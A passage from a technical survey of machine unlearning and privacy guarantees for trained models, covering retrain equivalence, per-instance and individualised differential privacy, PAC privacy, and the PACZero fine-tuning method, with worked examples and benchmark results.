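It is also unclear how much the private stage contributed to the savings. Phi scored 0.45 on overlap with the correct TOFU answers before that stage and 0.42 after it, compared with 1.00 after ordinary fine-tuning. Apparently, the base model had learned little about the authors, and most of the learning came from the later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the untouched pretrained model for the same five passes might have done as well, and it would have been exact for this dataset. A more informative test would start from a model pretrained with DP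 on the data in question, such as VaultGemma.

### Is there a single retrained model?

X's experiments show that the same retained data can produce different retrained models. With a 160-million-parameter model, he also removed the deleted texts and packed the remaining ones into full batches, as an ordinary retraining run would. The resulting weights differed from those of the replayed model in all four tests, although both models had trained on the same retained texts. Definitions that compare distributions allow for random differences in order within a run, but modern language models are trained in several stages, and developers choose the order of those stages deliberately.

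Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, examine what this means for *local* unlearning methods, which use only gradients computed on the records to be deleted (the forget set). The best known is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on those records. Local methods are popular for large models because they don't use the retained data.

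Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than records. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on the same datasets in the opposite order. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights, so the two models end at different places. Both then undergo the same gradient ascent. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between their weights, the difference after t steps is

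Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where η is the step size and X contains the features of the k deleted records. In every direction that those records span, the difference grows by a fixed factor at each step. Yu and colleagues prove that the models' predictions on new data eventually move apart exponentially as well. After enough steps, at least one of the models has to be far from any single retrained model.

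For example, suppose a model has one weight, the deleted record has feature 1 and target 0, and the step size is 0.05. Gradient ascent then multiplies the weight by 1.1 at every step. After 50 steps, starting weights of 1.0 and 1.1 grow to about 117 and 129, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to almost 12.

Gradient ascent still fails in the long run if each model has its own target, retrained with the stages in the original order. The two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models separate without limit, so at least one model must end up far from its own target. But this argument depends on taking many steps. In practice developers stop early, before the model collapses, and the theorem doesn't rule out a good match after a few steps.

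Yu and colleagues therefore tested shorter runs on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders. One dataset, the safety data, taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and its position moved from first to last across the four orders. They then ran one pass of unlearning on the safety data, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO.

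The loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent changed accuracy by between −22.5 and +5.9 points. Models also forgot the safety data most slowly when they had learned it last. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the log-probability of refusals fell by 2.9 in that case and by 7.2 to 14.9 in the others. A method that doesn't use the training order can't reliably match retraining if its results depend so heavily on that order, though these experiments don't measure how far the resulting models are from retrained ones.

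The result does not apply to certified methods. Yu and colleagues exclude procedures that use the retained data, change the original training or come with a certificate. These exclusions cover every method described earlier in this section, as well as noisy fine-tuning. Those methods still have to specify the order of the stages in their reference process, and a deletion from an early stage has to carry through all the later ones. This is hardest when a later stage trains on text the model wrote. Replaying that stage with the old text could bring back what the model had learned from the deleted record, so the developer would have to generate the text again.

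## Can a guarantee be fitted to each record?

Most of the certificates so far need enough noise to cover the worst case, but records differ greatly in how much they change a model. The thousandth polite hotel review barely changes it, while a single report of a rare disease may change it noticeably. A per-instance guarantee bounds the influence of one specific record in one specific dataset. For typical records, this bound can be far tighter than DP's. However, the bound depends on private data, so the developer can't simply publish it.

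### One dataset and one record

In DP, a single ε has to work for every dataset and every record. *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (Wang, 2017) instead fixes a dataset D and a record z, then finds an ε for which the DP inequality holds in both directions between D and D′, which is D with z added or removed. This ε is a function of D and z, and its maximum over all datasets and records is the ε of ordinary DP.

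| Guarantee | Datasets covered | Records covered | ε depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP | All | All | The procedure |
| Personalised DP | All | One | The procedure and the record |
| Per-instance DP | One | One | The procedure, the record and the dataset |

Suppose a town of 1,000 households publishes its average income, $50,000, after adding Laplace noise with a scale of $1,000. With Laplace noise, a household's ε is the amount it changes the average, divided by the scale. A household earning $51,000 changes the average by about $1, so its ε is about 0.001. A household earning $1,050,000 changes it by about $1,001, so its ε is about 1.

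Differential privacy would also have to protect households outside the town. Wang's example is the richest person on earth, whose income might exceed the whole town's. No reasonable amount of noise could hide that person's arrival, so the published average reveals that they live elsewhere, though Wang doubts that this would bother them.

Per-instance DP keeps the composition and post-processing properties of DP for each pair of dataset and record. It limits how well an attacker can tell D from D′, even if the attacker knows every other record. The bound for D doesn't apply to other datasets, so an attacker who can add or remove other training data may do better than it allows.

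### Adding up a record's own gradients

Standard accounting for private training charges every record as if its gradient had the maximum length C at every step. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, charge each record for the gradient it actually has. If a step sums the clipped gradients of all records and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a record with clipped gradient g loses

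α‖g‖² / (2σ²)

in Rényi divergence of order α. Because the length is squared, a gradient a tenth as long as C costs a hundredth as much. Suppose a record's gradient has length C for the first 100 steps and C/10 for the next 900, once the model has learned to predict it. Its total loss is that of 109 full-length steps instead of 1,000.

Adding up these losses needs a new proof, because ordinary composition requires the loss at each step to be fixed in advance. Here the loss depends on the record's gradient, which depends on the current model and therefore on the noise in all earlier steps. Feldman and Zrnic prove that the sum is still valid if it never exceeds a preset budget. To enforce this, their algorithm drops a record from training when its next step would take it over the budget. The decision depends only on the record itself and the models released so far, so it reveals nothing about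 anyone else. The procedure therefore satisfies ordinary Rényi DP, and records with small gradients can stay in training longer. In tests on handwritten digits, this improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

### How much typical records lose under DP-SGD

*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave the first per-instance analysis of DP-SGD. Researchers already knew that its standard privacy bound is tight for some specially constructed datasets, but that attacks on ordinary image datasets succeed much less often than the bound allows. They did not know whether the attacks were weak or the images were safer than the bound guaranteed.

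The analysis improves on the standard bound in two ways. First, at each step, it accounts for how similar the updates from different batches are. If many other batches would have produced nearly the same update, one record's presence reveals little to an observer. Second, over the whole run, it averages the privacy loss across the models that training is likely to reach, with extra weight on those where the loss is high. Standard accounting assumes the worst possible model at every step.

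On common benchmark datasets, many records had a lower ε than the standard bound, and some had less than a tenth of it. If the standard ε were 8, a tenfold reduction to 0.8 would lower the maximum accuracy of membership inference from 99.97% to 69%. Attacks on those records fail because the model reveals little about them.

Records that the model classified correctly generally had better bounds than those it misclassified. For some update rules, larger batches also improved the bounds, although they weaken the standard guarantee. The average over any large batch is close to the average over the full dataset, so updates from different large batches look alike.

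These figures are estimates, because the average is over all the models that training might produce. Thudi and colleagues estimated it by repeating the training several times. A few runs give a useful estimate, but even a few take a lot of computation for a large language model.

### Publishing the bound can reveal the data

A person might reasonably want to know their own ε, but it depends on everyone else's records, so revealing it can expose other people. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (Redberg and Wang, 2021) gives an example in which revealing one such number cancels all the protection the noise provides.

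A clinic publishes the number of patients with some condition after adding Gaussian noise with variance σ². It also tells anyone who asks how much their own record would affect the probability of the published number. This *ex-post* loss is the absolute logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities with and without the record. For a count Q and a published value o, it is

ε = |2o − 2Q − 1| / (2σ²)

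for somebody who is not in the data but would have added one to the count. Suppose the true count is 40, σ² is 4 and the clinic publishes 43.3. The outsider's loss is then 5.6/8 = 0.7. Solving the equation for Q gives o − 0.5 ± σ²ε, which is either 45.6 or 40. Only 40 is a whole number, so the outsider now knows the exact count.

Wang advised keeping per-instance values as a confidential certificate and not sharing them even with the people who contributed data. That is safe, but those people have no way of knowing how well the developer has protected them.

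Redberg and Wang offer two ways to publish more, both for models with a convex loss. Both train the model with DP by adding a random linear term to its loss, then publish a formula that people can apply to their own data to get an upper limit on their privacy loss. The simpler version replaces quantities that depend on other people's records with limits that follow from the noise and penalty settings. This uses no extra privacy budget, but makes the upper limit on privacy loss looser.

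The other version releases noisy estimates of those quantities, which uses part of the privacy budget. In a test on 30,000 credit card clients with a total ε of 1, 0.2 went to training the model and 0.8 to the report on privacy losses. The report became more accurate, but training at ε = 0.2 makes the model less accurate. When Redberg and Wang also counted the privacy lost through the report, this version's advantage over the simpler one disappeared.

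### Predicting which records are hard to unlearn

Per-instance privacy losses can also be useful when the developer keeps them secret. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) uses them to predict how much fine-tuning it takes to delete a record. It starts from Chien and colleagues' bound on how far the model diverges from a retrained one. The bound shrinks with every step of noisy fine-tuning. The paper replaces the worst-case value for the initial divergence with the record's own privacy loss, estimated from its gradient norms during training.

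The number of steps then grows with the logarithm of the loss. If ten steps halve the divergence, a record with eight times the loss of another needs about 30 more steps. The theorem can't give a practical number of steps for a deep network, because it relies on Chien and colleagues' bound, which is loose. It also leaves a remainder that fine-tuning can't remove, because the original training stopped before its distribution had settled.

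The predicted ranking of records is more useful. In experiments on several datasets and network designs, records with higher privacy losses took longer to unlearn, whether the fine-tuning was noisy, ordinary or a variant that pushes many weights towards zero. Sepahvand and colleagues also measured how far the model's loss rises along a straight line between the weights of two models. This barrier started higher for records with higher privacy losses, and fine-tuning had to lower it. Some measures of how hard a record is to unlearn need less computation and correlate strongly with its privacy loss, but the privacy loss picked out groups of records that were harder to unlearn. A developer could use the privacy loss to decide how long to fine-tune or to choose demanding test cases for an unlearning method, but not to certify that the unlearning worked.

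### Setting the deletion noise for one record

Benarroch and colleagues do provide a certificate, by matching the deletion noise to the record. The reference process is Sekhari and colleagues', a run without the record that goes through the same noisy deletion steps. During training, only the record's own gradient creates new distance between the runs. At step k it moves the model by η‖g_k‖, where η is the step size and g_k is the gradient of the record's loss. On a smooth convex loss, the other records' gradients don't push the runs apart, and each step multiplies any existing gap by at most some factor c ≤ 1. After T steps of training without noise, the gap is therefore at most

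N = η · (c^(T−1)‖g_0‖ + c^(T−2)‖g_1‖ + … + ‖g_(T−1)‖).

The developer needs to store only this one number per record and can update it during training. To delete the record, the developer takes K noisy steps on the retained data, which shrink the gap to at most c^K · N. Every weight receives Gaussian noise at each step, with standard deviation

s = c^K · N / (μ · √(1 + c² + … + c^(2(K−1)))).

μ is the largest shift between two standard normal distributions that still satisfies the chosen ε and δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is about 0.27.

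This certificate works for any smooth convex loss if training adds no noise. Noise makes the gradients random, and Benarroch and colleagues can then bound them for individual records only in ridge regression. Their main experiment used ridge regression with noise to train a linear head on frozen DINOv2 image features. The head estimated the distance to objects in indoor photographs from the NYU-Depth dataset, and its training records were 38,400 small patches from 150 photographs.

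For five representative patches, chosen from the 93% with smaller gradients, the required noise differed by a factor of about ten. Across all patches, the noise needed to cover every record was 45 to 52 times the smallest individual level, depending on ε. A second experiment trained a classifier without noise on DINOv2 features of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table compares noise set for the most influential training record with noise set for each record.

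| | NYU-Depth (typical error, in metres) | CIFAR-10 (average accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case noise, ε = 0.1 | 24.1 | 41.8% |
| Per-record noise, ε = 0.1 | 2.3 | 95.2% |
| Worst-case noise, ε = 1 | 3.0 | 82.0% |
| Per-record noise, ε = 1 | 0.61 | 97.8% |
| Median reduction in noise | 11 times | 161 times |

The distances in the photographs are all below 10 metres, so an error of 24.1 metres makes the model useless. On CIFAR-10, the team also retrained the classifier without each of eight images in turn to measure how far the weights actually moved. That movement varied by a factor of 2,000 between images, while the bound N was only 1.3 to 2.6 times too large. The savings therefore come from real differences between records.

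The noise level can reveal information about the deleted record, because it reflects how strongly that record influenced training. Someone who knew all the retained data could calculate the level for each candidate record and rule out those that don't match. Benarroch and colleagues prove that hiding the level completely would mean using nearly the worst-case noise for almost every request. As a compromise, they round it up to one of a few levels fixed in advance. With seven levels, each twice the one before, the choice reveals less than 3 bits, and no request gets more than twice the noise it needs. If two records share a level, an observer who knows the retained data can hardly tell which of them the developer deleted.

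### Choosing in advance what to protect

A developer can avoid data-dependent bounds by choosing different levels of protection before training. In individualised DP, each data owner sets an ε, and the DP inequality must hold with that value for all of the owner's records, whatever else is in the dataset. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *INO-SGD*, describe two existing ways to do this with DP-SGD, which are to sample an owner's records less often or clip their gradients to a shorter length. The Rényi loss is proportional to the square of the sampling rate and of the clipping limit, so halving either one cuts the owner's loss to a quarter.

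The model then learns less from people who ask for more privacy. Suppose two groups have equally many records, but one has half the other's clipping limit. If their gradients point far enough apart, for example at an angle of 127 degrees, a step that helps the less private group can make predictions worse for the more private one. If people with a stigmatised disease ask for more privacy, the model may become worse at diagnosing that disease. INO-SGD reduces the weight of less useful gradients in each batch, which improves accuracy for the more private group without breaking anyone's guarantee.

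Individualised DP assumes that data owners can judge what ε they need, which is hard even for experts. The definition also doesn't hide each owner's choice, so if mainly people with a disease ask for a low ε, asking for one suggests that the owner has the disease.

Other definitions protect only part of each record. Label DP covers the label, such as a diagnosis, and semi-sensitive DP covers certain features while treating the rest as public. For language models, selective DP protects only the words marked as sensitive, and redacted training masks marked passages before the model is trained on them. The person who sets the marks is usually not the person they protect, and may be a developer relying on a program that finds names and account numbers. Anything the program misses gets no protection under the strict form of these schemes. Unmarked text can also reveal what the marks were meant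 to hide, for instance if a masked diagnosis appears next to the name of a drug that treats only one disease.

*Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026) proposes a definition for tables of data, CorrDP, that gives sensitive features the usual limit of ε and other features a weaker limit of ε/d. The distance d, between 0 and 1, measures how much changing the other features shifts the probabilities of the sensitive features' values. If the chance of high blood pressure is one third in one age group and two thirds in another, then d = 1/3 and the limit for a change of age group is 3ε. At ε = 1, such a change can alter the probability of any output by a factor of up to 20, instead of 2.7.

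If only m_s of m features are sensitive, CorrDP can reduce the extra loss from privacy by a factor of √(m/m_s) under certain conditions. With four sensitive features out of 100, the factor is five. The theory applies to smooth convex losses and assumes the labels are public. The developer also has to decide which features are sensitive and know or estimate how they correlate, which is much harder for free text than for a table with an age column.

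### Do unusual records get the least protection?

The main objection to per-instance guarantees is that they are strongest for the records that need them least. Wang shows that in linear regression, a record's sensitivity is its prediction error multiplied by a measure of how unusual its features are. A patient with a rare disease will often score high on both. Thudi and colleagues found weaker bounds for misclassified records, and Benarroch and colleagues found that these records allowed the smallest reductions in noise. All 173 training images that their CIFAR-10 classifier got wrong needed at least 45% of the worst-case noise, while the median image needed less than 1%.

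How serious this is depends on how the developer uses the bounds. If the model already satisfies DP, unusual records keep that guarantee, and the per-instance analysis only shows that others are safer. But a developer might see the low average privacy loss and reduce the noise. The model could then have an ε below 1 for 99% of its records and an ε of 50 for the rest, which may include those of the people whom disclosure would harm most. A report of per-instance losses should therefore include the highest ones, though these also depend on private data.

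Feldman and Zrnic's filter sets the same privacy limit for everyone, so it avoids unequal protection. However, records with large gradients use up their budget first and drop out of training, so the model may learn too little about rare cases. The same can happen in individualised DP when people with a rare condition ask for more privacy.

Benarroch and colleagues' method gives every deleted record the same ε, but deleting a more influential record lowers the model's accuracy more. At ε = 1, deleting a CIFAR-10 image at the 99th percentile of influence lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 89.1%, while deleting the median image lowered it by at most 0.1 points. A developer could retrain the head for the hardest 1% of requests, which is quick for a linear model. The objection is therefore weaker for deletion than for privacy before deletion, when an unusual record is protected only if the original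 training protected it.

Per-record bounds can also make repeated text look safer than it is. If seven records contain the same secret, removing one hardly changes the model, so each has a low ε even if the model has memorised the secret. Wang's rule for groups adds up the bounds for removing the records one at a time, with each bound calculated for the dataset left at that step. The bound for the last copy may be very large. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a record with a low enough ε doesn't need unlearning at all. That can work for a single request. But if the owners of all seven records ask for deletion, the developer can't refuse each request by citing a bound that assumes the other six copies stay.

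## What does PAC privacy bound, and how can it reach zero leakage?

Per-instance DP gives a bound for the dataset a developer actually has. PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, introduced by Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas in 2023, instead treats that dataset as one random draw from a known set of possible datasets, and limits what a model or its answers reveal about the draw. The noise required depends on how much the output varies across the possible datasets, so a stable output needs little or none. One recent method fine-tunes language models of up to 8 billion parameters with provably zero leakage and little loss of accuracy. That guarantee covers only the random draw and doesn't limit what the model reveals about the whole collection of records behind it.

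### From mutual information to attack success

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) describes PAC privacy as a game. The developer draws a secret dataset D from a distribution P, runs a procedure M on it, and releases the output M(D), which may be a model or its predictions. The attacker knows P and M, has unlimited computing power, and uses the release to guess something about D. A criterion fixed in advance determines which guesses succeed. M is PAC private for that criterion if no attacker can succeed with more than a stated probability.

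Nobody knows the distribution real training data came from, so the developer creates one. The developer forms 128 overlapping subsets from a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and picks one subset at random as the secret. An attacker who knows the pool and all 128 subsets has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a given record is in the secret subset, and a 1 in 128 chance of guessing which subset it is.

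The developer sets a budget of B nats for the mutual information between the secret and everything released. This limits membership inference as follows. Before seeing the release, the attacker has ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, of uncertainty about a record's membership. If their guess is right with probability p, the uncertainty that remains is at most

h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The release must have supplied the difference, and it can't have supplied more than B. So

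ln 2 − h(p) ≤ B.

With a budget B of 1/4 nat, the binary entropy h(p) has to be at least 0.443, which limits the attacker's success rate p to about 84%. With 1/128 nat, h(p) has to be at least 0.685, which limits p to about 56%. For small budgets, the attacker's advantage over 50% is at most about √(B/2), so halving this limit requires cutting the budget to a quarter of its size.

| Budget B (nats) | Highest possible accuracy | DP's ε with the same ceiling (δ near 0) |
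|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 99.8% | 6.3 |
| 0.33 | 88.2% | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 83.8% | 1.6 |
| 1/128 | 56.2% | 0.25 |
| 0.00023 | 51.1% | 0.04 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

The same budget covers every other attack on the secret. If an attacker would succeed with probability p₀ without the release, their success rate p with it must satisfy

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ B.

*PACZERO* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no lower membership ceiling follows from the budget alone. A developer who published one record's true membership with probability p, and the opposite otherwise, would reach the ceiling exactly.

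### Noise that follows the variation in the output

To keep within the budget B, the developer runs the procedure on the possible datasets and measures how much the results vary. For a single number with variance v, Gaussian noise with variance v/(2B) is enough. If a statistic has a standard deviation of 10 across the 128 subsets, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 14 at a budget of 1/4 nat, and 80 at 1/128 nat. If all the subsets give the same number, v is zero and the developer can release that number without noise. For outputs with many coordinates, the noise is largest in the directions where the results differ most.

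DP-SGD has to limit sensitivity by clipping because nobody can tightly calculate the sensitivity of a deep network. PAC privacy doesn't need this limit and works for any procedure that can be run repeatedly. These runs can take a lot of computation, since each possible dataset may require training a separate model.

### A million private predictions

Zhu and colleagues apply this to a service that keeps its model secret and answers queries. They train one classifier on each of the 128 subsets in advance. For each query, every classifier predicts a label, and the spread of these predictions determines the noise. The service adds the noise to the prediction of the classifier trained on the secret subset, then releases the label with the highest score.

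After a few answers, the attacker considers some subsets more likely than others and can ask questions on which those subsets differ, so noise set for the original odds may be too small. The service therefore calculates the attacker's updated odds by Bayes' rule after every answer and uses them to set the next noise level. Zhu and colleagues prove that the information from successive answers then simply adds up, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Under the previous result for a fixed secret, the bound grew with the square of the number of queries, unless the developer used noise as large as a worst-case guarantee would need.

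At 2⁻³² nats per query, a million queries add up to 0.00023 nats, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%. On CIFAR-10, the service still reached 87.79% accuracy, compared with 97.37% for a classifier trained on all the images and 95.80% for one trained on half of them without noise. Accuracy dropped more on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where it fell from 84.02% to 56.11%.

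Accuracy barely changes between 2⁻¹⁶ and 2⁻³² nats per query because the noise affects only the queries on which the classifiers disagree. When they all agree, the answer is exact. At 2⁻³², if just one of the 128 classifiers disagrees, the noise is about 4,000 times as large as the difference between the two candidate labels, so the answer is effectively a random choice between them. Most of the accuracy at tiny budgets therefore comes from patterns that classifiers learn equally well from every half of the pool.

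The query budget runs out, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a model that they could publish. They asked the service to label 210,000 ImageNet images from the same ten classes. Only 58.66% of the labels were correct, because these images differ from those in CIFAR-10. A statistical filter kept the 40% of labels for which the noisy scores clearly ruled out every alternative, and over 95% of those were correct. A new model trained on them reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the service. By post-processing, this model has the same guarantee as the 210,000 answers, which limits the success rate of membership inference to 50.49%. The method needs a large set of suitable public images, but they can be unlabeled.

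### Private text generation

Generating text uses up the budget faster, because each token is a separate answer and becomes part of the next query. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) trained 128 LoRA adapters for GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on overlapping halves of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates and every adapter votes for one of them. The service adds noise to the secret adapter's vote and releases the winning token.

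All 128 adapters agreed on 83% of tokens. At 2⁻³² nats per token, the service predicted 42.4% of held-out tokens correctly, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for an adapter trained on all the articles. It kept about 74% of the gain from fine-tuning. Always choosing the most likely token makes GPT-2 repeat itself, so Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also let the adapters sample their tokens. The adapters use the same random numbers, so similar adapters still tend to choose the same token. With sampling, the service kept 84% of the gain.

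The success rate of membership inference again stays below 51.08% after a million tokens, though that is only 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each. The measured leakage was about 17% of the amount counted against the privacy budget, probably because every token counts, even though tokens on which all the adapters agree reveal nothing about the secret. Each token took five times as long to generate as with a single model, because all 128 adapters must run.

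The experiments also showed that a service can hide membership without hiding content. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani invented a secret text and made all the adapters whose subsets contained it, and only those, reproduce it. At a budget where an attacker could no longer tell whether the real subset contained the text, the service still emitted it, at about the same rate whether or not the real subset contained it. This happens because half the adapters vote for the secret token, so under heavy noise it is one of a few tokens with similar chances of release.

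Repetition makes this worse. Suppose a phone number appears in ten records, and an adapter can memorise it from one copy. A random half of the pool has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing all ten copies, so there is about an 88% chance that all 128 subsets contain the number. The adapters would then all vote for it, and the service would release it without noise. The guarantee would still hold, because releasing the number gives no information about which subset is the secret.

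### How PACZero trains on one sign per step

PACZero, Ertan and colleagues' method, applies PAC privacy to fine-tuning. Adding noise to a full gradient would require comparing updates with billions of coordinates across many possible datasets. PACZero avoids this with zeroth-order training, which estimates the slope of the loss along a single direction by evaluating the model at two nearby points.

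Each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random direction z in the space of weights. The direction doesn't depend on the data, so it can be public.
2. For every record in a pool of 1,000, the program measures the loss with the weights moved slightly forwards along z and slightly backwards. The difference gives that record's slope.
3. The program averages the slopes within each of the 128 subsets and keeps only the sign of each average.
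4. It releases one sign, based on the secret subset's, and moves the weights a fixed distance along z in the direction that the sign indicates should lower the loss.

When all the subsets that are still possible give the same sign, the program can release that sign without noise. An attacker who knows the pool could have calculated the sign in advance, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of any subset. Between 13% and 74% of steps were unanimous, depending on the model and task.

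When the subsets disagree, the program has to randomise the sign. It can add Gaussian noise, but a better method is to flip the secret subset's sign with probabilities chosen to keep the released sign correct as often as the budget allows. Suppose 96 of 128 equally likely subsets have a plus sign and the step's budget is 0.00033 nats, an even share of 0.33 nats over 1,000 steps. The optimal rule then releases a plus 99.94% of the time, so at such small budgets it is almost the same as releasing the majority sign.

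At a budget of zero, the rule always releases the majority sign of the 128 subsets, whichever subset is the secret. The released signs and the finished model therefore have no mutual information with the secret. At the same budget, the Gaussian version chooses the sign at random, with equal odds, unless all the subsets agree, so it learns only from the steps where they do. Ertan and colleagues describe these as the first guarantees of zero mutual information for fine-tuning a language model.

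### Accuracy and cost of the zero-budget version

The tests covered four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained in full and with LoRA. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive, and SQuAD asks for an answer found in a given passage, scored by word overlap (F1). The non-private baseline uses zeroth-order training on the whole pool for the same number of steps. These are the results for full fine-tuning with the majority sign:

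| Model | SST-2: untrained | PACZero, zero budget | Non-private baseline | SQuAD: untrained | PACZero, zero budget | Non-private baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.7% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 26.9 | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 61.2% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 36.6 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.7% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 85.2 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 64.8 | 87.8 | 89.0 |

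"Untrained" means before fine-tuning. Across all sixteen combinations of model, task and training method, the zero-budget version was at most 1.95 points below the baseline, and it beat the baseline in seven. The coin version did worse than the majority version in fourteen of the sixteen. Raising the budget from zero to 0.68 nats changed the accuracy of the better version by at most 1.76 points and did not always raise it.

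The non-private baseline is weaker than one might expect, because 1,000 zeroth-order steps are often too few to train a model fully. With 4,000 steps, the baseline for OPT-6.7B on SQuAD rose from 75.2 to 83.6, while PACZero reached only 79.0 in a single run. The gap at 1,000 steps is therefore small partly because neither method had learned much by then.

The privacy mechanism adds almost no computation. On one H100 processor, a step of full fine-tuning for OPT-1.3B took about 3.5 seconds with or without it. But every step has to evaluate every record twice. With LoRA, each step took 17 seconds for a pool of 4,000 records. At the measured rate of 4 milliseconds per additional record, a million records would take over an hour per step, or about 46 days for 1,000 steps. Using a small random batch at each step would solve this, but Ertan and colleagues say it needs a new privacy analysis.

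### What zero leakage leaves exposed

The majority sign depends on all 128 subsets, and therefore on every record in the pool, but the zero-budget version never uses the secret choice of subset. A developer could draw the secret after training the model, and the theorem would still hold. It would also hold for the non-private baseline, which trains on the whole pool, and for a model that had memorised the pool word for word, because neither model depends on which random half is drawn as the secret.

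The proof therefore shows only that the method hides which half of the pool the developer drew. It assumes that the attacker already knows the whole pool, so it doesn't cover whether a person's record was in the pool or what the record says.

A single record can change what the program releases. Suppose all 128 subsets have a minus sign, and one person joins the pool with a record whose slope is strongly positive. If the 64 subsets containing the record turn positive, the vote is tied, and PACZero releases a plus by convention. An attacker who knows the other records can calculate that the sign would have been minus without this person, and so learns with certainty that this person is in the pool. One record among 1,000 will rarely have this much influence, especially since PACZero clips each slope. But Ertan and colleagues confirm that clipping doesn't rule out such a change, and the guarantee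 doesn't limit how often it happens.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the release reveals nothing about the pool, and calls what it does reveal "distributional leakage". It leaves open whether an attacker who doesn't know the pool could reconstruct facts about it from the released signs. In the paper's tests, nine membership attacks performed no better than chance, but they tried to distinguish the secret half from the other half, and both halves had influenced the model in the same way. The results confirm the theorem but don't show whether an attacker could tell records in the pool from records outside it.

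PACZero limits what the model can reveal about the pool by releasing only one sign per training step. Anyone with the original weights, the public directions and the training settings can rebuild the model from these signs, so after 1,000 steps the model holds at most 1,000 bits about the pool, an average of one bit per record. This rules out large-scale memorisation, but 1,000 bits could in principle store thirty ten-digit phone numbers, or one sensitive yes/no fact about everyone in the pool. The same limit would apply if the program used no random halves and released the sign of the whole pool's average slope.

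When all 128 classifiers agree, private prediction also releases information drawn from the whole pool while counting no leakage. But a fact that appears in only one record can influence only the 64 classifiers trained on that record. They usually disagree with the other 64, so the service adds noise. The noise makes the answer less reliable but doesn't prevent the service from revealing the fact.

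### Is the comparison with DP like for like?

Papers on PAC privacy compare it with DP by matching their ceilings on the success rate of membership inference. Zhu and colleagues report that a ceiling of 51.08% corresponds to ε of about 0.04. They compare their 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 72.32% for the best model trained from scratch with DP at ε = 1, but note that DP lets the developer publish the weights. Ertan and colleagues note that DP reaches a ceiling of 50% only at ε = δ = 0, which would require infinite noise from a method that adds noise. The arithmetic is correct, but the PAC and DP ceilings measure different things.

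In DP's version of the game, the coin determines whether a record is in the data at all, and the bound holds whatever the other records are. In PAC privacy's version, it determines only whether the record is in the secret half. The record stays in the pool either way, and the developer uses the pool to set the noise or, in PACZero's case, to train the model. DP at a small ε protects a hospital patient who wants to hide that they were ever a patient, but a guarantee about which half of the patient files the hospital drew does not. Ertan and colleagues agree that DP at ε = 0 is "much stronger" than their guarantee.

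PAC privacy and DP also limit rare, severe leaks differently, because mutual information is an average. With a budget of 1/128 nat, a developer could publish the complete secret subset in one run out of 621 and nothing in the others. Membership inference would succeed only 50.1% of the time on average, well below the 56% ceiling, but that one run would make everyone's membership public. DP with δ = 10⁻⁵ would limit such a disclosure to one run in 100,000. PACZero's zero-budget version avoids this problem for the secret half, since no run reveals anything about it.

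PAC privacy has an advantage over DP when an attacker is interested in several records. Its budget covers the entire secret, so a million predictions reveal at most 0.00023 nats about the membership of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images combined. Under DP, the guarantee for a group weakens as the group grows. However, PAC privacy's guarantee for the group still covers only which records are in the secret half.

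The accuracy comparisons also depend on ε. On SST-2 with OPT-1.3B, PACZero at zero budget reached 90.1%, while the best DP run with ε of 1 or less reached 86.9%. At ε = 2, a DP method that combines 16 directions per step beat PACZero on OPT-6.7B, scoring 93.8% to 91.6% on SST-2 and 82.9 to 77.1 on SQuAD. A fairer comparison would run the same attack on models from both methods and measure how well it distinguishes records used in any part of training from records the developer never had.

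The PAC guarantee is most useful when the pool is public and only the selection is sensitive. For example, a company might train on a secret half of a public document collection and want to hide which documents it chose. Even then, a positive budget is more informative, because the zero-budget version of PACZero doesn't use the selection.

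## How much less noise is needed to rule out only one kind of attack?

A developer can keep DP-SGD and set its noise to stop one particular attack, instead of adopting a different definition such as PAC privacy. On a social network, for instance, everyone can see who has an account, so membership needs no protection, but private messages do. Rebuilding a message takes more information than confirming that somebody is a member, so less noise may be enough to prevent reconstruction. How much less depends mainly on how easily the attacker could guess the message without the model.

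### The chance of rebuilding a record

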